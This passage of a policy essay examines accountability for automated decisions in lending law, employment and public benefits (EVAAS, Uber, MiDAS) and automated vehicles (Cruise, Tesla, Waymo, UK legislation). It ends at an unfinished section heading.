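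The Bureau argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" characteristics such as race. The Fair Housing Act also forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, a phrase that refers to the effect of an action. The Supreme Court relied heavily on that phrase when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. ECOA has no similar phrase, and the Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows these claims. Regulation B had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s, which the Bureau considers much weaker evidence than the words of the law.

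The Bureau also worries that lenders who fear disparate impact claims will take race into account to even out their results, which may be unconstitutional. It thinks the claims discourage new ways of lending, including AI models that could give more people access to credit.

The critics have a good reply on the wording. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in 1971, when it first recognised disparate impact in employment law. Congress passed ECOA three years later. Some commenters on the rule noted that the Fair Housing Act's own section on lending does not mention effects either, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it. The Bureau answers that other parts of the Fair Housing Act mention effects or imply that such claims exist, and that ECOA has no such parts.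 Courts could reasonably go either way.

The Bureau is less convincing about AI. Requiring proof of intent makes sense for a loan officer who dislikes certain applicants, but a model has no intentions. If it gives lower scores to people who often move house, the lender that bought it may never have checked who those people are. Commenters told the Bureau that intent would be especially hard to prove with automated models. The Bureau replied that lenders still can't use neutral rules as a deliberate cover for discrimination, and that Congress had chosen to leave other disparities alone. That position does not help an applicant refused under a rule that nobody chose for its effect on her group, and it gives lenders less reason to look for such rules.

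The study of the online platform partly supports the Bureau's worry about race, because correcting that model would have meant using race and gender in individual decisions. But lenders can reduce many disparities without doing so. The hypothetical lender could stop penalising people for moving house. It would need information about race to discover the problem, but it could then treat every applicant the same way.

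Most of the 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, and the rule now faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in May 2026, arguing among other things that the Bureau had misread the law and had not responded properly to comments. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second suit in a federal court in Massachusetts, *Law360* reported. It challenges all three main changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which helps represent the plaintiffs.

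Borrowers can still sue a lender over disparate impact under ECOA before these cases end, and they can ask the judge to reject the Bureau's reading, because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a law. But they will probably have to do so without federal help. The Bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it had stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed the concept from its guidance and deferred upcoming fair lending examinations (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*).

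### Where borrowers can still bring a claim

Someone refused a mortgage is in the best position to challenge lending discrimination, because the Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans secured by a home. In January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its regulation on disparate impact, but that would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Act allows disparate-impact claims.

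The act does not generally cover credit cards, personal loans or car loans, where the change will probably matter most, according to LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Unlike ECOA, the act also does not protect people from discrimination based on age or on receiving public assistance.

How well the law protects these borrowers depends heavily on where they live. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws against credit discrimination, and some state laws protect more groups than ECOA does. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

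In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used algorithms to assess applicants. She alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. One model had considered how often people from an applicant's college defaulted on their loans. An applicant with a perfect record could lose points because other students had defaulted, and Campbell said this disproportionately hurt Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that the company automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and gave some people inaccurate reasons for refusal.

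The case settled, so no court tested these allegations. But the settlement required Earnest to test its models for unfair results, set up formal oversight of them and report to the attorney general. Campbell could demand the company's records, compare its treatment of different groups and insist on changes. A student refused a loan could do none of this, because she had only a letter about her own application.

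Lenders are challenging state rules as well. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block New Jersey's new rule on disparate impact. It says the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Mississippi, by contrast, has no credit discrimination law of its own. If the invented lender made car loans there, a borrower could challenge the effects of its rule about moving house only after persuading a judge that the Bureau was wrong about ECOA.

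## Contesting decisions at work and in public services

A borrower who is refused credit in America can get the lender's reasons but has no right to contest them. Workers and benefit claimants sometimes have that right, because constitutions, employment law and European data protection law can oblige an organisation to hear them. Whether being heard helps them depends on what the listener knows and can change.

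### What counts as contesting a decision

Suppose a warehouse dismisses a woman because its software recorded her as idle for forty minutes. Contesting the dismissal means challenging it before someone who must consider her argument, answer it, and change the outcome if she is right. She might argue that her scanner was broken, or that she was helping an injured colleague and the idle-time rule should allow for that.

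Correcting data is narrower than contesting a decision. Suppose a warehouse dismisses a worker for scanning nothing for forty minutes, when her scanner was broken. It could amend its record to show the broken scanner and still refuse to take her back, just as a credit bureau can delete a stranger's default from an applicant's file without the bank reconsidering the loan. If she had stopped scanning to help a colleague, the record would be accurate and there would be nothing to correct.

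Many people contest decisions by appealing, which means formally asking for a second decision, usually from someone more senior. Some appeals only check whether the first decision-maker followed the procedure. If the limit is thirty minutes and the software recorded forty, she could lose such an appeal without anyone discussing her colleague.

She could also get a hearing with a manager who listens and sympathises but has no authority to overrule the software. Outsiders will find this hard to detect, because the file shows a meeting followed by a decision, as it would after a proper hearing.

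*Meaningful human review* is supposed to prevent this. A trained person looks at the evidence again and has the authority to overturn the system's output. This standard is close to the definition in Colorado's AI legislation.

### Houston's secret scores

From the 2011–12 school year, the Houston Independent School District rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model licensed from the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. Each teacher's index was this difference divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, and teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. The teachers' expert pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 fall in different bands but are not meaningfully different.

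According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the school district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It never came near that target, but 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of three school years.

Texas law let a teacher facing dismissal bring a representative to her hearing, cross-examine witnesses, present evidence and address the school board. But nobody at the hearing could tell her whether her score was right. SAS kept its software and formulas secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district did not check the scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them, even with far more access than any teacher would get.

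The district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not correct them promptly. It told teachers that changing one person's information meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. Judge Stephen Smith found the effect on other teachers' scores even more troubling than the cost, because if each score depended on all the others, a teacher could not verify hers without everyone's data.

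Smith relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs after drug tests. The controllers could question the laboratory's director, but they could not run their own tests because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that this was unfair. Smith thought the teachers were in much the same position. He did not think SAS had to publish its secrets, but he thought the district should stop using the formula to dismiss teachers if it could not give them a fair hearing while the formula stayed secret.

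On 4 May 2017 Smith allowed the teachers' claim that the hearings were unfair to continue and dismissed all their other claims. He never gave a final judgment in their favour. The district settled that October, about six years after it began using the scores, and it had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Kun's statement that the teachers "won in court" about a decade after the algorithm's introduction overstates both their success and how long it took.

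According to the union's press release, AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not independently test or challenge. It also agreed to pay $237,000 in legal costs and set up a panel of district and faculty representatives to discuss how it appraised teachers. The teachers had not sued for damages, and the announced terms include nothing for colleagues who had already left.

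Smith dismissed the teachers' claim that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging them. The teachers said it gave unstable results and was biased against people with certain kinds of classes. Smith held that even if they were right, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". His ruling therefore helps teachers whose scores were miscalculated much more than those whose scores were calculated correctly but measure the wrong thing. A district could meet his objection by publishing its formula and still use a poor measure.

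### Uber's reviewers in Amsterdam

The Houston teachers got a hearing without the information they needed, but several Uber drivers got neither a hearing nor the information. Uber closed the accounts of four drivers it accused of fraud and told them its decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud.

Uber argued that the GDPR's limits on automated decisions did not apply because its software only flagged accounts. Two employees from a specialist team then investigated, and both had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court accepted this as meaningful human intervention.

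In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber had described a procedure but not explained how the employees influenced these particular decisions. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. It concluded that the reviews were little more than a "purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner 2023).

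The fourth driver lost. Uber had told the driver what the alleged fraud was and held an interview before closing the account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. It is sensible to look for an interview, because it can bring out facts the software lacks. But an employer could learn to hold a short interview and then do what the software recommended.

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber to tell the drivers whose claims succeeded which factors it had considered and roughly how much weight it had given each. It rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified saying nothing. In related cases, it granted most requests from drivers at Uber and its rival Ola to learn how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud.

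The legal researcher Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the rulings a partial victory because the court limited this right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A driver may therefore lose the right if a human reviewer did even a little, even when the algorithm mattered just as much as in a fully automated decision. Metikoš prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which in 2020 ordered an explanation for a decision that was not fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's later AI Act partly fills this gap for high-risk systems.

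The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had sent two of them only further details of the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement from the drivers' union, ADCU, says that Uber owed the two drivers €4,000 for each day of delay, which had by then reached 146 days. The judge thought Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model.

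In 2020, more than 170 French Uber drivers complained to France's data protection regulator, CNIL, through a human rights organisation. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator, which handles Uber's European cases, fined the company almost €825 million for deactivating drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

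A driver can dispute a dismissal because it is a single event, but nobody is going to appeal against each of the small decisions an algorithm makes when it offers someone dozens of rides a day. A foundation, Stichting WIE International, is therefore suing on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries over how the company allocates rides and sets pay. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of its claim, cites a preliminary estimate by the consultancy Oxera that 48% of drivers in a Dutch sample ended up earning less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The foundation commissioned that estimate, and its claims are still allegations. But even if Uber wins, an individual driver could not have investigated the question alone, just as a refused borrower could not.

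### Michigan's fraud finder

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. In many cases, the software also found people guilty and set their penalties.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a related suit against officials and contractors, a federal appeals court described the claimants' account of how this worked. They said MiDAS could spread someone's earnings evenly over a quarter, much as the Australian benefits system spread them over a year. If a man lost his job five weeks into a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits, he would seem to have been earning during the eight weeks he was out of work.

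The system then sent him a questionnaire asking whether he had intentionally given false information. If he did not reply within ten days, it treated his silence as evidence of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming benefits. The agency could demand the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a mistaken debt of $1,000 could become $5,000 before interest. It could also take the money from wages and tax refunds.

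MiDAS appeared to give people a say, through a questionnaire and a right to appeal, but many did not know they had been asked anything. The questions were also about people's intentions, when the real problem was how the agency had calculated their earnings.

STPP, a public policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused of fraud between 2013 and 2015, and gives an error rate of 93% (University of Michigan STPP, 2024). That rate came from the agency's later review of 22,427 automated findings. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that, according to a fuller review, the agency had wrongly found fraud in 85% of the 40,195 cases the software decided alone and in 44% of another 22,589 cases with some human involvement.

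The second figure is especially useful for judging human review, because nearly half of the accusations were wrong even with a person involved. The comparison does not prove that the agency's staff halved the error rate, since they may have handled different kinds of cases.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and a federal settlement in 2017 made its reforms binding. Compensation took much longer. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) describes a suit that began in 2015 and reached the state's Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court decided which plaintiffs had sued in time. In 2022 it held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their rights under the state constitution, as the ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency*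 explains.

A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024, nearly nine years after the suit began. It covered about 3,000 people, a small fraction of those wrongly accused. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), the judge congratulated the lawyers on recovering everything the state had taken from the people they could represent, "given the limitations set forth by the (Michigan) Supreme Court". The agency had separately refunded about $21 million after its own review, but a refund does not compensate someone who went bankrupt in the meantime.

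Three months later the same agency received preliminary approval for a $55 million settlement over a different failure. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Court gives preliminary approval to pandemic-era class action settlement* (2024) says that workers had accused it of ordering them to repay pandemic benefits before it resolved their appeals. These workers could appeal, but appealing was of limited use while the agency was already demanding the money.

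### What a chance to argue changes

Researchers have studied discussion less than any other part of accountability. Kun notes that work on AI concentrates on requests for information and the responses to them, and often leaves out debate. The problem is older than AI, and Kun cites a 2013 paper in which Brandsma and Schillemans found very few studies of public administration that measured discussion between officials and those they answer to. They thought discussion helps both sides, because an official may learn what people really want and people may work out what matters to them.

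The evidence is better on whether a chance to argue makes decisions *seem* fair. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a loan decision by an algorithm and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest it. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

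That result fits the Amsterdam case quite well. Someone who is told that an employee oversaw the decision still doesn't know whether the employee would listen to her.

People who contest a decision care about who reviews it. When Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people in 2022 to choose between review processes, participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. In a 2025 study of 223 people, Yurrita and colleagues found that the decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest participants thought the decision-maker was, which in turn affected how fair the decision seemed.

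These experiments are limited because most participants judged imaginary decisions and had no money or job at stake. Perceived fairness is also an unreliable guide for designing a system. If people let a stranger jump the photocopier queue for a meaningless reason, they may also be satisfied with an appeal button when nobody reviews the appeals. A company that only wanted fewer complaints could therefore add the button without paying for reviewers.

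### Reviewers who agree with the machine

A human reviewer protects people only if she notices when the system is wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect because people are bad at judging when an algorithm has made a mistake. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and shift the blame for it onto the front-line staff who use it. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that oversight works in practice.

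Newer experiments mostly support this pessimism. In 2025 Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with ones that favoured no race, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time. Some still followed the recommendations even when they thought they were poor.

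The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Germany and Italy. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory AI as from a fair one. Their professional experience did not enable them to recognise the discrimination, which the researchers could see by comparing many decisions.

Time pressure can make review even worse. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a computer system to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody can read a medical file in that time, even if they have the authority to overrule the computer. Cigna disputed ProPublica's description of the process.

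Most of this evidence concerns reviewers who check a recommendation using the same information as the machine. An affected person who contests a decision can supply new information, such as proof that her scanner was broken. This gives the reviewer a specific reason to disagree, so the reviewer no longer has to guess which of many outputs might be wrong. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against using human oversight as a substitute for letting people contest decisions, but much weaker evidence against contesting itself. Few of them test what happens when the affected person takes part in the review.

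### How few people appeal

Some of the best data on appeals comes from American health insurance, though insurers do not report how many refusals involved AI. Medicare Advantage plans are government-funded private insurance, mainly for older people. In 2023 they fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed against only 11.7% of these refusals, but insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those challenged.

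That means about 306,000 appeals succeeded. The other 2.8 million refusals stood because nobody appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 81.7% of the rest were wrong too. But if even a quarter would have been overturned on appeal, about 700,000 patients missed out on care, more than twice as many as the appeals helped.

Success rates for appeals vary a lot. In the federal marketplaces for people who buy their own health insurance, patients appealed against fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and insurers reversed 44% of the refusals that were appealed. A high success rate can mean that the reviewers are fair, that the original decisions were careless, or both, while a low one can mean that the decisions were good or that the reviewers defer to them. We can learn very little from a low number of complaints unless the organisation also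 reports how many people knew they could complain.

A right to appeal can widen the gap between groups, even when everyone has it, if some groups use it less or gain less from it. Carlos Avenancio-León and Troup Howard studied property taxes in Cook County, Illinois. They found that minority homeowners were less likely to appeal the official valuations of their homes, less likely to win if they did, and tended to get smaller reductions when they won.

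### Bias and delay

The strongest case against human review is that the reviewer may make worse decisions than the machine. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. They seem to have overruled it largely because they were biased or mistaken, not because they knew something the test had missed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants' prejudices also affected their choices, even when the AI was fair.

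This is a good reason to limit when people can overrule an algorithm, but a weaker reason to refuse an appeal from someone who has evidence. A manager who simply prefers another candidate should have to explain why, and the organisation should check whether her exceptions turn out well. But the managers in the study made exceptions on their own initiative, while a claimant with eight weeks of missing payslips can point to a particular mistake. An organisation can also record the reasons for each reversal and compare reversal rates across groups, which would expose some of the reviewers' bias.

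Delay is harder to avoid. Some participants in Yurrita's loan experiment thought that involving people conflicted with deciding quickly, and that considering someone's circumstances conflicted with treating everyone consistently. An app would be useless if every small decision it made required a full hearing. American courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing what the person could lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra safeguard would help and how much it would burden the government. By that test, a family about to lose its income is owed a hearing beforehand, while a driver who gets one unappealing ride offer is owed very little.

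Who has to wait for the outcome of an appeal also matters. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court held that officials had to hear welfare recipients before stopping their payments, because a poor family could not survive until a later hearing corrected a mistake. A public body that keeps paying during an appeal will sometimes pay people who aren't entitled to the money, and it won't recover all of it. But the body can bear that loss more easily than a family can go without food, and continuing to pay gives it a reason to hear appeals promptly.

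Most affected people never appeal, so better appeals will not help them. When an appeal exposes a fault in the system, the organisation should look for everyone else the fault affected and reopen their cases without waiting to be asked. Michigan's agency eventually did something like this when it reviewed its old fraud findings. If it had done so after the first few successful appeals, it could have spared thousands of people from being accused.

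## Automated vehicles and the people they put at risk

A pedestrian hit by a driverless car has no decision to appeal. She did not apply for anything, nobody wrote to her, and she may not learn that a computer was driving until the car hits her. She also has to share the streets with these cars, whereas a borrower who is refused a loan can try another lender and can find a contact in the bank's letter. The borrower may get a refusal reversed by providing better evidence, but that cannot undo a pedestrian's injuries.

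Before a crash, a person at risk from automated vehicles can question their use only as a member of the public. In August 2023, after hours of public comment, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services, voted 3–1 to let Waymo and Cruise charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire chief had objected that the cars kept getting in her crews' way, but the city had no veto. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. She was owed a more personal form of accountability than a public hearing, starting with an explanation of what the car had done to her.

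### What an account of a crash contains

An account of an automated vehicle's crash consists mainly of recordings. Camera footage shows what was in front of the car, and the logs show whether the software recognised a person, where it predicted she would go and when it began to brake. Even if the footage shows a pedestrian in plain view, investigators need the logs to tell whether the software failed to detect her or wrongly predicted her path. Engineers would have to repair those two faults differently.

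Investigators also need to know which version of the software was running at the time of the crash, because the company may have updated every car since then. They need to know what the company's remote staff did as well. Robotaxi companies employ people who remotely advise cars that get stuck, and a wrong answer from one of them could cause a crash that looks like a software failure.

In the United States, an injured person generally has no right to an automated vehicle's recordings unless she sues. Police can get them with a warrant, and regulators can demand them during an investigation. In a lawsuit she can request them through discovery, when each side must give the other relevant evidence, but lawyers and technical experts are expensive. So a cyclist who breaks a wrist swerving around a robotaxi may not find a lawyer to take her case, even if she has a good claim.

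The federal government publishes a little information. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The agency kept the order under the Trump administration, which some people had expected to scrap it. The revised version, which took effect on 16 June 2025, made reporting considerably easier, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

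According to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*, a company must report a crash on a public road if its automated system was running in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an airbag, among other things. In a May 2026 notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, NHTSA asked for approval to collect these reports for another three years.

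A pedestrian could probably find her own crash in the published data by its date and place, but the company writes the description. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) reviewed the reports on 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. Nearly all the descriptions contained redactions, and some were entirely redacted. The researchers work for or with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund.

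The entries about remote staff were also inconsistent. Cruise's driverless crashes appear in the data with a remote operator or assistant, while Waymo's appear with no operator, although Waymo also uses remote assistance. A person hit by one of these cars could not rely on these entries to learn whether anyone had been assisting the car remotely.

### What Cruise told the regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco when a human driver hit her, knocking her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and drove away. The robotaxi braked hard but also hit her and stopped with her underneath.

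Its software then mistook the impact for a collision with the side of the car, after which it would normally pull over out of the traffic. The car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7 miles an hour, which Teoh and colleagues say probably injured her further. An engineering firm hired by Cruise later found that her feet and lower legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras, but the software had not kept track of them.

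Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, knew about the dragging by the next morning. Its public statement had described the hard braking but had not mentioned that the car moved again. On 3 October its staff met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that nobody from Cruise mentioned what happened next. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

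Cruise said it had shown the DMV everything. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video at several meetings with officials, but that internet problems had probably stopped the officials from seeing it properly. The staff did not describe the dragging aloud because they had decided to rely on the video.

Even on this kinder version of events, officials did not get an account. They did not know that the car had moved a second time, so they could not ask about it, including why the car couldn't tell that someone was underneath it. The woman was in hospital and took no part in these meetings.

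On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to collisions, and its chief executive resigned.

In 2024, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted giving federal investigators a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it. According to news reports, Cruise settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million.

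All three fines, about $2.1 million in total, punished Cruise for what it told officials or left out. Lindberg's minimum for accountability requires this kind of penalty for failing to inform the forum. Nobody fined the company for dragging a woman along the road, which was addressed by the suspension, the recall and a private settlement that paid her without a public hearing.

GM said it closed Cruise because of growing competition and the cost of expanding the service. Regulation may also have contributed, since Cruise had lost its permits in the state where it did most of its business. It might have kept some of them if its staff had described the dragging on the first day.

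### A jury in Miami

Anyone who wants to question a car company in public usually has to sue it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the speed, but the driver is supposed to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

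*The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that Tesla had told the plaintiffs during discovery that it did not have important data from the crash, and that a hacker working for them then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla eventually found its own copy and denied hiding it on purpose. Most injured people could not have afforded that kind of search.

In August 2025 jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), they awarded compensation of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The Miami jury could divide responsibility between the driver and the company that built the system, whereas prosecutors had charged only the woman in the driver's seat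 after the 2018 Tempe crash.

Tesla has appealed, and several groups have asked the federal appeals court to reverse the verdict. One of them, the Washington Legal Foundation, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages exist to punish wrongdoing, and that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. But the driver's larger share of the blame does not excuse the company's part.

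The size of the award is easier to criticise. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation if it does not throw out the case. That would be about $128 million, counting only the compensation that Tesla owes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) page lists the appeal as still pending, more than seven years after the crash.

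The verdict is an imperfect guide to robotaxi cases because a robotaxi has no driver to share the blame, so the company loses one of its best defences. The injured person would still normally have to prove that the company was negligent or its product was defective, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

### Traffic notices and recalls

For years, California police who saw a driverless car run a red light had no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, they have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the car's behaviour as dangerous. If it misses the deadline, it may lose its permit.

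Wheelfront complains that the notices carry no fine, but a traffic fine would hardly matter to a company with thousands of cars. The DMV says it will investigate each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke a company's permit if the company cannot fix the problem (The Washington Times, 2026). Those penalties are a much bigger threat than a fine, if the DMV has enough staff to investigate.

A more serious weakness is that only a police officer can issue a notice. A pedestrian who jumps out of a robotaxi's way can complain to the company or the DMV, but her complaint does not trigger the deadline that a notice does.

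A robotaxi company can usually carry out a recall by sending new software to its whole fleet, so a mistake by one car can lead to a correction in all of them. Punishing one careless human driver does very little to improve the others. But a recall only helps if the new software works, and twice in 2026 Waymo's cars repeated a mistake after a recall.

One of these mistakes was driving past stopped school buses, which children may be getting off. Waymo updated its software and recalled 3,067 cars, according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. Waymo said it had finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall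 filing.

The other mistake was driving into closed construction zones on freeways. In June 2026 Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past signs showing that a ramp was closed, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. On 5 November three more Waymo cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic on a freeway.

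California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard" and said the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt near Burlingame, and temporarily restricted freeway driving in other states.

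By the end of the month Waymo had announced two more recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire fleet. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one concerned closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had solved one problem before filing the recalls and was still working on the other.

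Kun treats the update as the purpose of accountability, but a company can update its software without solving the problem, so somebody else has to check. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation almost a year after Waymo said it had finished the repair, and children were getting off buses throughout that time. California acted on the freeways within a week, so road workers did not have to sue anybody or wait for one of them to be injured.

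### Britain's authorised companies

Britain has tried to settle in advance who answers for a driverless car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can legally drive itself only after the government has authorised it, and each authorised model must have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that takes responsibility for how it drives. The company must show that it is competent, reputable and able to pay for its obligations.

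If the car breaks a traffic law while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for it. She still has duties such as insuring the car, and must take over when it properly signals her to. The regulator can fine the company, order it to change the car or compensate people, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not automatically become the criminal defendant in her place. Companies that run cars with nobody in charge on board need a separate licence.

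The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to give the government false safety information or to withhold it, and a more serious offence applies if someone dies or is badly injured. A company that acted as Cruise did, but in Britain, would therefore be subject to a law that Parliament wrote with this behaviour in mind. Independent inspectors can investigate what caused a crash without having to decide who was to blame.

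Under a 2018 law, the car's insurer must pay an injured pedestrian if the car caused the accident while driving itself. She does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the software was defective, though she may get less if she was partly at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This is much easier for her than years of litigation in Miami.

The Act does less to give her an explanation. It concentrates on what companies must tell the regulator, so she may still need a court's help to see the car's logs, even if data protection law lets her obtain footage of herself. Most of this is also still only planned. In 2025 the government said it intended to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027 and to allow some pilot services earlier.

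### How much safer Waymo's cars are

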